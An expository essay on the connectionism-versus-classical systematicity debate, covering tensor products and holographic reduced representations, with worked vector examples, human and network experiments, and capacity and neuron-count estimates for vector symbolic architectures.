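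Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, spells out how an internal language of the mind explains the systematicity of thought. If that language contains "Jack", "Jill" and "loves", and allows any sentence made of a noun, a transitive verb and another noun, it can form "Jack loves Jill", "Jill loves Jack" and "Jack loves Jack".

Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast this with a small network in which a node for "A and B" has connections to a node for A and a node for B. Activating the first node activates the other two, so the network infers A from "A and B". A machine that writes symbols on a tape can make the same inference, but its expression "A and B" contains the symbol A. In the network, only the designer's label for the node contains an A, and changing the labels would not change how the network runs.

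A network of this kind could have a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". A designer can add the missing node, but would have to do the same for every other pair of thoughts, which leaves the general regularity unexplained. Fodor and Pylyshyn don't think replacing each node with a pattern over many units helps, since such a pattern need not have parts that mean something on their own.

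In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991; first published 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin pose a dilemma for connectionists. If connectionists can't explain the systematicity of thought, they lack an adequate theory of cognition, but if they explain it with processes that respond to the parts of mental representations, they have at best shown how to implement a Classical model. Guarini compares implementation to the relation between machine language and Fortran. A programmer can describe exactly what a Fortran program does without mentioning machine language, and on the Classical view a psychologist can likewise describe thought without mentioning networks.

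The philosopher David Chalmers found a logical flaw in Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument against networks. Everyone agrees that a network can implement a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, and that a Turing machine can handle structured sentences. But nothing in the argument exempts such networks, so Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, concludes that it proves too much. He traces the mistake to the step from single nodes to patterns. A single node ties a concept to one place, whereas a distributed system can represent the same concept by different patterns in different combinations. Lormand, who defends much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's position, also finds that they say almost nothing to justify this step.

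Chalmers's objection undermines the claim that networks can't represent structure, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma, because Fodor and Pylyshyn can still reply that any network that succeeds implements a classical symbol system. To answer them, a connectionist needs a network that handles structure without implementing one.

### Smolensky's reply

Smolensky replied that the representations in networks do have constituents. *How to Compose Contents* (Werning, 2002) describes an early example, in which the vector for a cup with coffee is a sum that includes a vector for coffee, which encodes features such as brown and liquid. The coffee vector varies with context, so coffee in a cup and coffee in a glass have different vectors. Fodor objected that a system might then be able to represent a cup with coffee and a glass with tea, but not a cup with tea and a glass with coffee.

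Tensor products avoid this problem because each filler has one vector that can combine with any role. A sentence vector has constituents in the sense that it is a sum of bound role-filler pairs, and unbinding can recover those constituents. But processing takes place in individual units, and no step has to pick out John and then Mary, as a Classical program would.

We can check this on a holographic reduced representation (HRR), writing ⊛ for circular convolution:

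John loves Mary = (lover ⊛ John) + (loved ⊛ Mary)

This leaves out the verb, which a designer can add to the sum as another vector. HRRs normally use long random vectors, but three elements are enough to show the steps. Let John be [2, 0, 1], Mary [1, 3, 0], the lover role [0, 1, 0] and the loved role [0, 0, 1]. With these roles, binding to lover shifts a vector one place to the right and binding to loved shifts it one place to the left. The element that falls off one end reappears at the other. The two bound pairs are [1, 2, 0] and [3, 0, 1], which add up to [4, 2, 1].

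| Sentence | Vector | Unbinding with lover | Nearest name | Unbinding with loved | Nearest name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | [4, 2, 1] | [2, 1, 4] | John | [1, 4, 2] | Mary |
| Mary loves John | [0, 2, 5] | [2, 5, 0] | Mary | [5, 0, 2] | John |

Unbinding here reverses the shift, and clean-up then picks the name whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. All four answers are correct. Unbinding with a name instead of a role gives a noisy version of the role, so the system can also find John's role. It can't return the pair lover ⊛ John as a unit unless the clean-up memory contains that pair.

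Some operations act on the whole sentence without extracting anything from it. Let lover* and loved* be the vectors that undo binding to each role. Binding the sentence to (lover* ⊛ loved) + (loved* ⊛ lover) swaps the lover and the loved, and adds some noise. In the example this is the same as binding to [0, 1, 1], which turns [4, 2, 1] into [3, 5, 6]. Unbinding and clean-up then return Mary as the lover and John as the loved. This supports Smolensky's claim about processing, at least for a simple case with roles that a designer chose.

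### Are the constituents really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin replied that a tensor product does not have constituents in the relevant, Classical sense. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their definition, under which one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. Anyone who writes down "John loves Mary" has also written down "John". But a network can hold [4, 2, 1] in its units while [2, 0, 1], the vector for John, appears nowhere in it unless a further process unbinds it. Fodor and McLaughlin argue that absent parts can't cause anything, so no process can respond to them.

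Fodor and McLaughlin are right that John's vector isn't present in the sentence vector, and Smolensky himself described such constituents as imaginary. Their conclusion that the constituents therefore have no causal power is harder to accept. If we replace John with Bill in the HRR, most or all of the numbers in the sentence vector change, and so do the results of operations on it. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, argues that atomic vectors cause the complex vector to have certain mathematical properties, which cause systematic behaviour, and that the constituents have causal power because causation passes along this chain. A defender of Fodor and McLaughlin could answer that Hadley has found a cause in the vector's history, whereas a Classical constituent acts while the system is processing the sentence. Hadley anticipates this objection and replies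 that a Classical constituent may also have its effect only after some algorithm has analysed the whole expression.

Chalmers tested the claim with trained networks. He took simple sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each of three positions, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 matching passive ones. He trained one network, of a type designed by Jordan Pollack, to compress each sentence into a pattern over 13 units and to unpack it again. He then trained a second network on 75 sentence pairs to turn the pattern for an active sentence directly into the pattern for its passive. When he tested it on the other 50 active sentences, every output unpacked into the correct passive sentence. The reverse transformation also worked every time.

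This is a counterexample to the claim that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly present. The counterexample is limited because the compressing network had already learned all 250 sentences, including the test sentences. With 75 of the 125 pairs drawn at random, the second network had also almost certainly been trained on every word in every position. Chalmers offers the network as proof that such processing is possible, not as a model of how people learn, since people don't need to see more than half of all possible sentences.

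According to Hadley, McLaughlin later complained that the network ignored details of the English passive, such as the change in the verb's ending, and relied on training. Hadley thinks these objections unfairly change the original test, because Fodor and Pylyshyn's own examples only involve reordering and taking apart representations.

### Possible or necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin also had a more general objection, which would apply even if every network in the debate worked perfectly. They held that a theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, and that showing a network can be systematic doesn't do this. In a passage that Chalmers and Hadley both quote, they grant that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent "b loves a". But he could equally well wire one so that it can represent "a loves b" if and only if it can represent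 *The Last of the Mohicans*. They think a Classical architecture leaves no such choice, because anyone who can represent "a loves b" already has all the constituents of "b loves a".

Guarini answers that "connectionist architecture" is too loose a term for this comparison. The question of systematicity is asked only of symbol systems with the right kind of grammar, and the relevant comparison is with networks designed as tensor products. Given vectors for the fillers and roles, multiplication and addition treat all fillers alike, so a system that can represent Jack loving Jill can also represent Jill loving Jack.

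He gives the same answer to the complaint that a vector, unlike a sentence, has no unique set of parts. A sum of vectors can be split in different ways, just as 7 is both 3 + 4 and 2 + 5. Guarini points out that "Jack loves Jill" can also be split into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A Classical system has a mechanism for dividing the sentence into words, and a tensor product network likewise has a mechanism for recovering the vectors that went into the sum.

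Chalmers thinks Fodor and McLaughlin consider the wrong alternatives. A human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this counts against the law that human thought is systematic. In his view, the law depends on whether a mind of the relevant kind would still become systematic if it had grown up in different circumstances. A complete theory would therefore identify the property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces it. Chalmers admits that connectionists had done only the first.

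Hadley questions whether a Classical architecture must be systematic. Having the symbols "a", "loves" and "b" isn't enough for a system to form "b loves a", because it also needs algorithms that can recombine them. Fodor and McLaughlin assume that Classical systems have suitable algorithms but call the equivalent wiring in connectionist systems arbitrary, though natural selection could have produced either. In a 1994 passage that Hadley quotes, Smolensky went further and said that Classical theorists get systematicity "by assuming it". Hadley finds this unfair, since they at least outline an explanation when they refer to structure-sensitive processes.

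One can easily construct a Classical system that is not systematic. For example, a grammar could put "John" in a class of words that can only be subjects and "Mary" in a class that can only be objects. The system would have literal constituents and rules that depend on form, yet it could produce "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". An HRR can fail in the same way. The mathematics of convolution doesn't prevent a designer from giving John and Mary separate vectors for each role and leaving out Mary-as-lover, or from adding a filter that blocks Mary from the lover role.

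An HRR without such restrictions that has vectors for John, Mary and both roles can encode both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", because convolution works on any two vectors. But the clean-up memory can introduce an asymmetry in recovery. If it contains only "John loves Mary", the system can recover that sentence as a unit from a larger one, but it can't recover the inner sentence of "Bill knows that Mary loves John" in the same way. Both the Classical grammar and the HRR guarantee systematicity if we assume that every filler can go in every role, but neither explains why a mind should satisfy that assumption.

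### The charge of mere implementation

If vectors can explain the systematicity of thought, they could be an alternative to a Classical architecture or only a way to build one. One of Guarini's two reasons for calling them an alternative is that a tensor product doesn't contain its parts. A Classical system handles complex representations by handling the parts they contain, so the steps of the two systems don't match up one to one.

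Guarini's other reason comes from Smolensky's idea of a split-level architecture. The symbols and rules of a Classical program describe it completely, so we can use them to predict what it will do next, as long as the hardware works. In Smolensky's nonlinear networks with distributed representations, a description in terms of concepts is approximate, and only the equations for individual units are exact. Fodor and McLaughlin had replied that every science gets more precise as it moves to a lower level, and that a chemist's explanations are legitimate even if quantum mechanics is more exact. Guarini answers that this misses the difference, because a conceptual description of a split-level network would be approximate even on perfect hardware, while a symbolic description of a Classical program would be exact.

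Whether an HRR is split-level depends on what we require it to do. According to the formula (lover ⊛ John) + (loved ⊛ Mary), unbinding with lover gives John, and it usually does. But with short vectors or many pairs, noise may make the clean-up memory return a wrong name, and when this happens depends on the vectors' actual values, which a description in terms of roles and fillers leaves out. When the roles in a tensor product are at right angles, recovery is exact, and the symbolic description covers everything that binding and unbinding do. By this criterion, an exact tensor product looks much more like an implementation than a noisy HRR does.

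In 1995 Smolensky published a version of his theory in which vectors encode Classical trees, the branching diagrams that show how the parts of a sentence fit together. In this version, the trees explain the systematic behaviour, but only the activity of the units causes it. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objected that Smolensky wants the explanatory benefits of Classical structure without structure that causes anything. The HRR example gives some support to both sides. The formula for "John loves Mary" predicts the results of unbinding, so it has explanatory value, but it predicts them because the designer computed the vector from the formula. Someone who finds such a formula in a brain or a trained network would still have to explain how it got there.

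Aydede rejects an assumption that both sides had come to share, that a language of thought requires concatenation, or placing the parts of a representation side by side. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined a language of thought by two conditions, that complex representations be built from simpler ones and that processes respond to the form of these representations. Neither condition specifies how the parts must be physically arranged. Van Gelder, whose distinction Gentner and Markman borrowed, had argued that Classical theorists are committed to concatenation and that this distinguishes them from connectionists. Fodor and McLaughlin's definition of a constituent matches his view. Aydede considers concatenation a detail of implementation, so he concludes that a network that meets both conditions without it has a language of thought, perhaps a new and exciting kind. Lormand had reached a similar conclusion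 about tensor products in 1991.

By this standard, "John loves Mary" in an HRR counts as a sentence in a language of thought, provided that the system's processes respond to its structure. Aydede leaves open whether any network of the time fully met that condition. His argument undermines both the connectionists' claim to have refuted the language of thought and Fodor and McLaughlin's reason for excluding connectionist models. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, had already noted that many connectionists were trying to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

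Werning reviews the dispute and sides with Fodor, with a reservation. He argues that systematicity of thought requires the meanings of a representation's parts to combine, as well as their forms. His example is the idiom "red herring". Someone might be able to think about red coats and old herrings but not about red herrings, because the meaning of the idiom does not come from "red" and "herring". This matters for the HRR, because computing a vector for "Mary loves John" isn't the same as understanding the sentence.

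Werning then argues that meanings can combine only if the parts are present in the whole, as Fodor says. But this argument assumes that what a mental state means depends on its causes and effects, a theory that Fodor rejects. Fodor therefore needs another argument for literal constituents, and Werning doesn't find one in Fodor's book.

Chalmers asks why it should matter if connectionist networks merely implement a Classical account. He imagines two behaviourists, Fido and Pavlovian, who tell the first cognitive psychologists that their theories must either ignore conditioning or merely implement behaviourism. The psychologists would reply that conditioning is real but only one part of the mind. Chalmers says the same about compositional structure, which seems less important in perception, motor control and judgements of similarity. A network could implement a Classical account of sentence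 structure without implementing a Classical account of the whole mind.

### Phillips and Halford's experiment

Most of this debate took for granted that people generalise purely from structure. Phillips and Halford, in *Systematicity*, looked for evidence of this in experiments by Halford, Bain and Maybery, who had designed a task in which familiarity could not help. Each task used four nonsense strings, such as PEJ, BIP, SIY and JAS, and two shapes. Participants saw a string with a shape, predicted which string came next, and then learned the right answer. Each pass covered all eight combinations in random order, and participants repeated it until they got everything right or had made six passes. They did four tasks in a row, each with new strings and shapes.

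Nobody told the participants that all the tasks had the same hidden structure. The four strings correspond to the corners of a square. One shape always moves horizontally to the neighbouring corner, and the other always moves vertically. Suppose that PEJ with the first shape leads to BIP, and SIY with the second shape leads to PEJ. If PEJ is the top left corner, BIP must be the top right and SIY the bottom left, which leaves JAS for the bottom right. Someone who understands the structure can therefore predict that BIP with the second shape leads to JAS, without having seen that pair.

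On the first pass through the fourth task, a group of 12 participants made an average of 2.00 errors out of eight. Participants could have done fairly well without using the square, by noticing that a string never leads to itself and that no combination of string and shape occurs twice. Phillips and Halford estimated that this strategy would produce 3.34 errors on average. The difference was significant at the usual threshold only on a one-sided test (t = 1.89 with 23 degrees of freedom). The result supports the view that people transfer structure to new materials, but one small group is weak evidence for a general law of thought.

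Phillips and Halford then tried a standard feedforward network, in which activity passes only from input to output. It had six input units, one for each string and shape, then layers of three and two hidden units, and four output units. The network had no units for strings it had never seen, so Phillips and Halford reused the same units for new materials and reset the connections to random values. The network then had to learn what each input meant while keeping what it had learned about the square.

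At first the network couldn't learn many of the patterns in the second task, so the researchers gave it as much help as possible. After it had learned the first task, they reset only connections from one input string, retrained it on seven of the eight combinations and tested it on the eighth. When they reset one connection, the network got the eighth combination right in 7 of 10 runs. When they reset all three connections from that string, it did not generalise. The right output unit was the most active in 2 of 10 runs, which is no better than chance, and in the four runs where the network had learned all seven training combinations, it got the eighth wrong.

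They did not simulate a simple recurrent network, which also takes its previous hidden state as input. They argued that it would do worse because it has all the connections of the feedforward network plus extra ones, so the training examples constrain it even less. The argument is plausible for this task and training method, but it doesn't show what networks with other architectures or much broader training can do.

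The tensor network does well in Phillips and Halford's analysis, but they worked it out on paper and did not train it. They store each fact as the outer product of three vectors, for example PEJ ⊗ first shape ⊗ BIP, and add the products. Any two elements of a fact then retrieve the third. This matches another experiment by Halford and colleagues, in which participants who had seen PEJ lead to BIP could name the missing shape. A network with simple two-way links between items could not do this, since each string has equally strong links to both shapes.

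To predict that BIP with the second shape leads to JAS, the tensor network uses one stored tensor to translate BIP and the shape into a corner and a direction. It uses another to find the next corner, then the first again to translate that corner into JAS. Phillips and Halford supplied the square and the translation from strings to corners, but participants had to discover both. The comparison therefore shows that a tensor network can represent what people learned, but not that it learns as they do. It also compares a hand-built model with one that had to learn from examples. Phillips and Halford present the network as an illustration of useful properties, not a complete model, and accept that it "can be regarded as an implementation of a classical (relational) system".

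Phillips (2000) argues in *Constituent similarity and systematicity* that a network must be able to represent relations independently of what fills them, as tensor models do. This is again the requirement of role-filler independence. The feedforward network's localist input units gave it no similarities between items to exploit, which might explain its failure, but such similarities would help only in some cases. For example, a network that has learned similar vectors for red, green and blue may well extend the inference from "John painted the chair red" to the colour of the chair from one colour to the others. But people also understand "John painted the chair mango", even if they have only met mango as a fruit. If John painted the chair aka, they can answer "aka" when asked its colour, without knowing that the word is Japanese for red. Nothing in their experience would have made the vector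 for "aka" resemble those for colours.

### Which disputes evidence could settle

Researchers can investigate how systematic people's thinking is. Phillips and Halford cite van Gelder and Niklasson on the inference from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P". Most people get it right when the premises concern a familiar subject, but performance drops sharply when the premises are abstract, although the structure is the same. Hadley adds that young children don't show strong forms of systematicity in the earliest stages of language learning. Some critics have concluded that thought isn't systematic and that there is nothing to explain. McLaughlin (2009) maintains in *Systematicity redux* that thought is systematic, once the notion is properly spelled out. The answer depends largely on whether the claim is about what people can think or how reliably they reason, since someone who fails an abstract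 logic problem may still understand every sentence in it.

Experiments can also measure how far a network generalises to new fillers and new positions, and how much training it needs. If a network performed as well as people on Halford's tasks after similar experience, Phillips and Halford's argument against that type of network would fail. Chalmers says we lack an account of why brains reliably end up systematic, and evidence about development could in principle supply one.

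Other disagreements would remain even with all of this evidence. Some philosophers think that systematicity is part of what we mean by "thought", so that a creature unable to think that Mary loves John could not count as thinking that John loves Mary. Lormand replies that we could call such a creature's states pseudothoughts and still ask why people have so many thoughts and no pseudothoughts. Experiments can't settle whether an explanation must rule out every alternative, as Fodor and McLaughlin demand, or whether identifying a mechanism and how it arose is enough. They also can't settle whether a constituent must be physically present in the whole, since Fodor and McLaughlin make that true by definition and Aydede rejects the definition.

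Niklasson and van Gelder wrote in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that they knew of no major supporter of the Classical view who had conceded in print that a network had met the challenge. Smolensky later said that his exchange with Fodor and Fodor's co-authors persuaded neither side, according to *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, a blog post about his work.

The charge that vector systems merely implement a Classical architecture is partly a matter of definition, since it depends on what counts as Classical. It is also partly an empirical question, because a description in terms of symbols may not predict everything that a noisy vector system does. Nothing in a Classical program that stores "John loves Mary" would make it confuse the two names, whereas a noisy HRR sometimes will.

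## How much structure fits in one vector

A vector system is more likely to confuse John with Mary the more its vector holds, because each role-filler pair in the sum adds noise that makes the other pairs harder to recover. Critics have argued that this noise, or the larger vectors needed to avoid it, rules out vector representations for structures as large as those people handle. A short calculation gives the size of the noise for the multiply-add-permute scheme.

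### The noise in a sum

Suppose a vector of n elements holds k pairs, each the product of a random role vector and a random filler vector of +1s and −1s:

memory = (role₁ × filler₁) + (role₂ × filler₂) + ... + (roleₖ × fillerₖ)

Multiplying by role₁ gives filler₁ plus k − 1 unwanted products. The clean-up memory then scores each vector in its vocabulary by taking its dot product with this result and dividing by n.

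For the right filler, the filler₁ term contributes 1 to the score. Each unwanted product contributes the average of n random signs, which has mean 0 and variance 1/n, so the right filler scores 1 on average, with variance (k − 1)/n. For a wrong filler, all k terms are noise, so it scores 0 on average, with variance k/n. The noise in the two scores is uncorrelated, so the variances add, and the right filler's lead over any one wrong filler averages 1 with variance (2k − 1)/n. A retrieval error occurs when this lead falls below zero.

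The table applies this to vectors of 1,000 elements and a vocabulary of 1,000 items, treating the noise as normally distributed.

| Pairs in the vector | Standard deviation of the lead | Wrong items expected to beat the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | less than one in a billion queries |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 12 |

With 50 pairs, the clean-up memory returns a wrong item in about 12 percent of queries, not the 70 percent that the figure of 0.7 might suggest. Every wrong item is compared with the same right filler, so when that filler happens to score badly, several wrong items outscore it at once.

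The noise depends on the ratio of pairs to vector elements, so storing twice as many pairs requires a vector about twice as long. Vocabulary size matters much less. With 10 pairs, even a vocabulary of a million words would produce almost no errors.

The calculation assumes that the filler vectors are unrelated, and capacity is lower when they are similar. In a model of analogy, Spot and Fido usually have similar vectors because both are dogs. If their similarity is 0.8, Spot's score exceeds Fido's by only 0.2 on average. The noise in that difference also shrinks, but by less. With 20 pairs in 1,000 elements, Fido scores higher than Spot in about one query in 90, whereas any particular unrelated word does so in about one in five million.

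### What nesting adds

If nothing is rounded, nesting in this scheme doesn't in itself add noise. Multiplying by a vector of +1s and −1s doesn't change the size of the noise, and a nested structure multiplies out into a flat sum. The vector for the Spot episode is a sum of six terms, even though Spot is part of an event inside a causal relation. But deeper structures usually have more parts. A tree that branches in two at each level has 32 items at depth five and 64 at depth six. With 1,000-element vectors, storing 32 items gives 0.03 wrong items per query, and storing 64 gives 2.5.

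If each sum is rounded back to +1s and −1s, deeper structures need longer vectors. Adding three vectors and rounding gives a result that agrees with each of them in three quarters of its elements, a similarity of 0.5. If that result becomes one of three vectors in a larger rounded sum, the similarity of its parts to the whole, after unbinding, drops to 0.25. The noise stays the same size, so the vector has to be four times as long to recover an item one level further down as reliably.

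HRRs have a different problem. Their unbinding is only approximate, so errors build up. Schlegel and colleagues measured this error by binding a random vector of 1,024 elements to up to 40 others in turn, unbinding them one at a time and comparing the result with the original. HRRs did slightly better than a version of multiply-add-permute with continuous values, and worse than a scheme that binds by matrix multiplication.

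The usual way to keep track of which role lies inside which is to permute the vector's elements. Chung, Lillemark and colleagues (2026) designed a chip for an alternative in which every element is a small matrix, so that the order of multiplication matters. Elements that are m-by-m matrices take m² times as much storage as single numbers.

### Measured capacity

Schlegel and colleagues also compared how many pairs different schemes can hold. They drew 1,000 random vectors as a vocabulary, bound randomly chosen roles to fillers, added up between 2 and 50 pairs, and tried to recover every role and filler. They repeated this ten times at each of 33 vector lengths, from 4 to 1,156 elements, and looked for the length at which 99 percent of answers were right. The lengths for 15 plain vectors and for 15 bound pairs were:

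| Scheme | Elements for 15 vectors | Elements for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HRR with complex numbers | 330 | 340 |
| Sparse binary, shifted in segments | 320 | 410 |
| Multiply-add-permute, whole numbers | 470 | 490 |
| HRR | 510 | 520 |
| Sparse binary, shifted as a whole | 320 | 570 |
| Binary spatter code | 750 | 750 |
| Multiply-add-permute, rounded | 790 | 780 |

The noise calculation predicts these results well. For 15 pairs in 490 elements it gives an error rate of 0.9 percent, almost exactly the threshold in the experiment. It also predicts that rounding a large sum should increase the required length by a factor of π/2, or about 1.57, and the observed increase from 490 to 780 elements is a factor of 1.59. In most schemes, adding bound pairs requires only slightly longer vectors than plain addition, though the sparse binary schemes are an exception.

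The table gives the number of elements, which doesn't translate directly into memory because an element of a binary spatter code is a single bit, whereas an element of an HRR is a real number. Schlegel and colleagues note, however, that HRRs often work at low precision. Even with one-bit elements, a vector takes more memory than a plain list. Fifteen pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 take about 300 bits as a list and 750 bits as a binary spatter code, which also needs 750,000 bits for its clean-up memory. In return, a vector tolerates damage to its elements and supports operations on the whole structure at once.

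In a second experiment, Schlegel and colleagues held the number of vectors in the sum at ten and enlarged the vocabulary. In every scheme they tested, the vocabulary could grow exponentially with vector length without loss of accuracy. Plate had found the same for HRRs.

As a rule of thumb, multiply-add-permute with a vocabulary of 1,000 needs about 33 elements per pair. The physics problems that Forbus and colleagues used averaged 87 relations. If each relation contributes its name and two arguments, that makes 261 terms, which would need about 8,500 elements. Computers can easily handle a vector that long.

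Capacity also depends on the task. Schlegel and colleagues represented each of 21 languages by the sum of the vectors for all the three-letter sequences in 1,000 sentences. The individual sequences could not be recovered from such a sum, but recognising the language of a new text required only that its vector be more similar to the sum for the right language than to the other 20.

### Proven bounds

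Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023), in *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, prove results of this kind without assuming that the noise is normal. They represent a set of items as a long list of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each item in the vocabulary, and treat the sum of the items' vectors as a random compression of that list. Such compression approximately preserves lengths and overlaps, by a standard theorem called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma.

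For multiply-add-permute without rounding, they consider M pairs of sets and ask how many items the two sets in each pair share. Let N be the largest product of the two sets' sizes. To get every count exactly right, except with probability δ, a vector length proportional to

N × log(M/δ)

is enough. Checking whether one item belongs to a set of k items is the case where N = k, and the bound then agrees with the calculation above: the length grows in proportion to k and only logarithmically with the number of questions. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it gives a rate of growth and no specific length.

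Counting the items that two 20-item episodes share gives N = 400, so the theorem's guarantee requires vectors 20 times as long as those needed to check for one item in one episode. A model of analogy that compares whole episodes with a single dot product therefore gets a noisier result than one that checks items individually. The whole-episode model may not need an exact count if it only has to rank episodes by similarity.

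*Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information* (Mirus, Stewart and Conradt, 2020) measured the capacity of plain sums and of structures that encode spatial positions by repeated convolution, and found that it depended only on vector length. Repeated items are a special case. In the simple scheme above, a pair added three times produces nine times the noise variance of a pair added once. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* (2025) describes a method that recovers a sum containing any number of copies, as long as the number of distinct items is bounded. The number of copies could then record an item's position in a list, although retrieval by a neural network might fail when there are many copies.

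### How many neurons

The scaling objection is most serious for theories of the brain, where a scheme has to fit into the available tissue. In *Compositionality and Biologically Plausible Models*, Stewart and Eliasmith estimated how many neurons four schemes would need. They assumed vocabularies of several thousand words or more and, for three of the schemes, about 100 neurons for each group or vector element.

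Stewart and Eliasmith began with LISA, a model of analogy by Hummel and Holyoak in which separate groups of neurons stand for concepts, for concepts in roles and for whole propositions. With 4,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs, each noun can be the agent or the object of each verb, which takes 16 million groups. A group for every possible proposition takes 2,000 × 4,000 × 4,000, or 32 billion. The human brain has about 100 billion neurons, so even a few neurons per group would be too many. The estimate assumes the brain must have a group ready for every proposition. Stewart and Eliasmith considered recruiting spare groups as needed, but argued that the connections could not change in the few seconds it takes to read a new sentence.

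The neural blackboard architecture of van der Velde and de Kamps avoids this explosion with a limited number of general-purpose neural assemblies that can connect temporarily to any word. For 50,000 words and 20 assemblies of each type, Stewart and Eliasmith estimated that it would need about 8 million neural groups and 800 million neurons, or 50 square centimetres of cortex. Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith (2013), in *Biologically Plausible, Human-scale Knowledge Representation*, estimated 480 square centimetres for 60,000 words, nearly ten times as much. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed number of assemblies.

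| Scheme | What it needs more of as structures or vocabularies grow | Estimate by Stewart and Eliasmith |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | a group for each possible proposition | over 30 billion groups |
| Neural blackboard | connections from every word to every assembly | 800 million neurons |
| Tensor product | elements multiplied together at each level | 1.2 billion neurons |
| HRR | elements in proportion to the number of terms | 350,000 neurons |

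The tensor product estimate is the least secure. It multiplies 3,500 by 3,500 elements and then by 100 neurons, but Stewart and Eliasmith took the length of 3,500 from their calculation for HRRs. In their own simulation, with noisy neurons and 25,000 words, tensor products needed vectors of only 20 elements for a relation with two arguments and 30 for one with four. With 30 elements, a filler bound to two roles takes 27,000 numbers, or 2.7 million neurons, which is about eight times the HRR estimate rather than several thousand times. The number of neurons still grows exponentially, and two more levels would multiply the 2.7 million by 900.

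The HRR figure comes from a formula by Plate. Stewart and Eliasmith report that 3,500 elements can hold up to 100 terms from a vocabulary of 50,000 words with 99 percent accuracy. The multiply-add-permute calculation gives an error rate of about 5 percent at that length and needs about 4,400 elements for 99 percent accuracy. The difference matters little to the comparison, since either length fits into a few square millimetres of cortex. Stewart and Eliasmith also warn that noisy neurons and non-random vectors would need more elements, and their working simulations at the time used only 100 elements.

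Stewart and Eliasmith also consider how each scheme fails. A blackboard with ten noun assemblies can represent up to ten nouns perfectly but cannot represent an eleventh. Errors in an HRR increase gradually as the structure grows, which they think is closer to how people behave under mental load.

### Chunking

A structure too large for one vector can be divided among several. If 64 pairs are summed in one vector of 1,000 elements, an average of 2.5 wrong items will match better than the right one. Dividing the pairs into eight chunks, each a sum of eight pairs, leaves almost no errors. A ninth vector can then bind each chunk to a role, and the clean-up memory stores the chunks as items. To find a filler, the system unbinds its chunk from the ninth vector, cleans up the chunk to remove the noise, and then unbinds the filler from the clean copy.

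Chunking turns one operation into a sequence of operations. Schlegel and colleagues note that Plate needed a separate readout machine to decode chunked sequences, and something has to control which chunk it decodes next. The clean-up memory must also store a new entry for every chunk, including chunks of a sentence nobody has heard before.

A designer can build the top vector from the chunks themselves or from arbitrary labels for them. If it contains the chunks, episodes with similar chunks still have similar top vectors, and a single multiplication can still replace Spot with Fido everywhere. Labels make the top vector easier to read, but detecting that similarity or replacing Spot then requires opening the chunks, so comparing episodes begins to resemble following pointers in an ordinary computer program.

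Crawford and colleagues used labels in their model of WordNet, a hand-built database that links 117,659 sets of English synonyms by relations such as "is a kind of" and "is part of". Each concept has two vectors of 512 elements. One is a random label, and the other describes the concept through the labels of its neighbours:

dog = (isA ⊛ canine label) + (partOf ⊛ pack label)

Unbinding isA from this vector gives a noisy version of the label for canine. An associative memory then compares the noisy label with every label in the database and returns the full vector for canine, which the next step can start from. Crawford and colleagues built this from simulated spiking neurons, which communicate by brief pulses as real neurons do. They calculated the connection strengths instead of training them.

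The model answered all 2,000 questions that required a single step, such as what kind of thing a dog is. It was right 95.5 percent of the time when asked whether one concept could be reached from another through any number of "is a kind of" links. For simple sentences built from randomly chosen concepts in up to six roles, it recovered the fillers with 99.6 percent accuracy. Crawford, Gingerich and Eliasmith (2015) extended the work to recursively structured sentences in a journal version with the same title.

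The whole network has 2,506,980 neurons, which would occupy about 15 square millimetres of cortex. This is good evidence that a human-sized vocabulary can be represented with a feasible number of neurons, but weaker evidence about how much one vector can hold, because each vector describes only one concept and its immediate neighbours. About 94 percent of the neurons belong to the associative memory, which is localist and gives every concept its own population of 20 neurons. This memory grows in proportion to the number of concepts, which takes far fewer neurons than a group for every possible proposition, but the number stays manageable only as long as the model doesn't need to store every new sentence there.

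### Recursive binding on a fixed budget

Clean-up memories take up most of the space in conventional software too, since every item in the vocabulary needs a vector as long as the one that holds the structure. In *Recursive Binding on a Budget*, Pence, Yamada and Singh (2026) reduce this storage with a method they call orthogonal subspace carving. They also make the size of the representation independent of the depth of the structure.

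Each filler consists of p short vectors of d elements. The method joins the roles that lead to a filler, such as "subject" within "sentence 5", into one text label, then uses a standard scrambling function to convert the label into a random set of directions in the d-element space. To bind the filler to those roles, it removes the part of each short vector along those directions, rescales what is left and takes the outer product of the p results. The product always has dᵖ numbers, whether the label contains one role or 48. The memory is the sum of N such products. To test whether a filler is in the memory, the system binds it to the same label and takes the dot product with the memory. The result is 1 if the filler is present, plus noise with standard deviation √((N − 1)/dᵖ).

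With 1,000 bindings, p = 2 and d = 200, Pence and colleagues retrieved the right filler 99.77 percent of the time. The best of 14 vector symbolic architectures reached 13 percent with 4,096 elements and 36 percent with 8,100. The new method was as accurate at a role depth of 48 as at a depth of 1.

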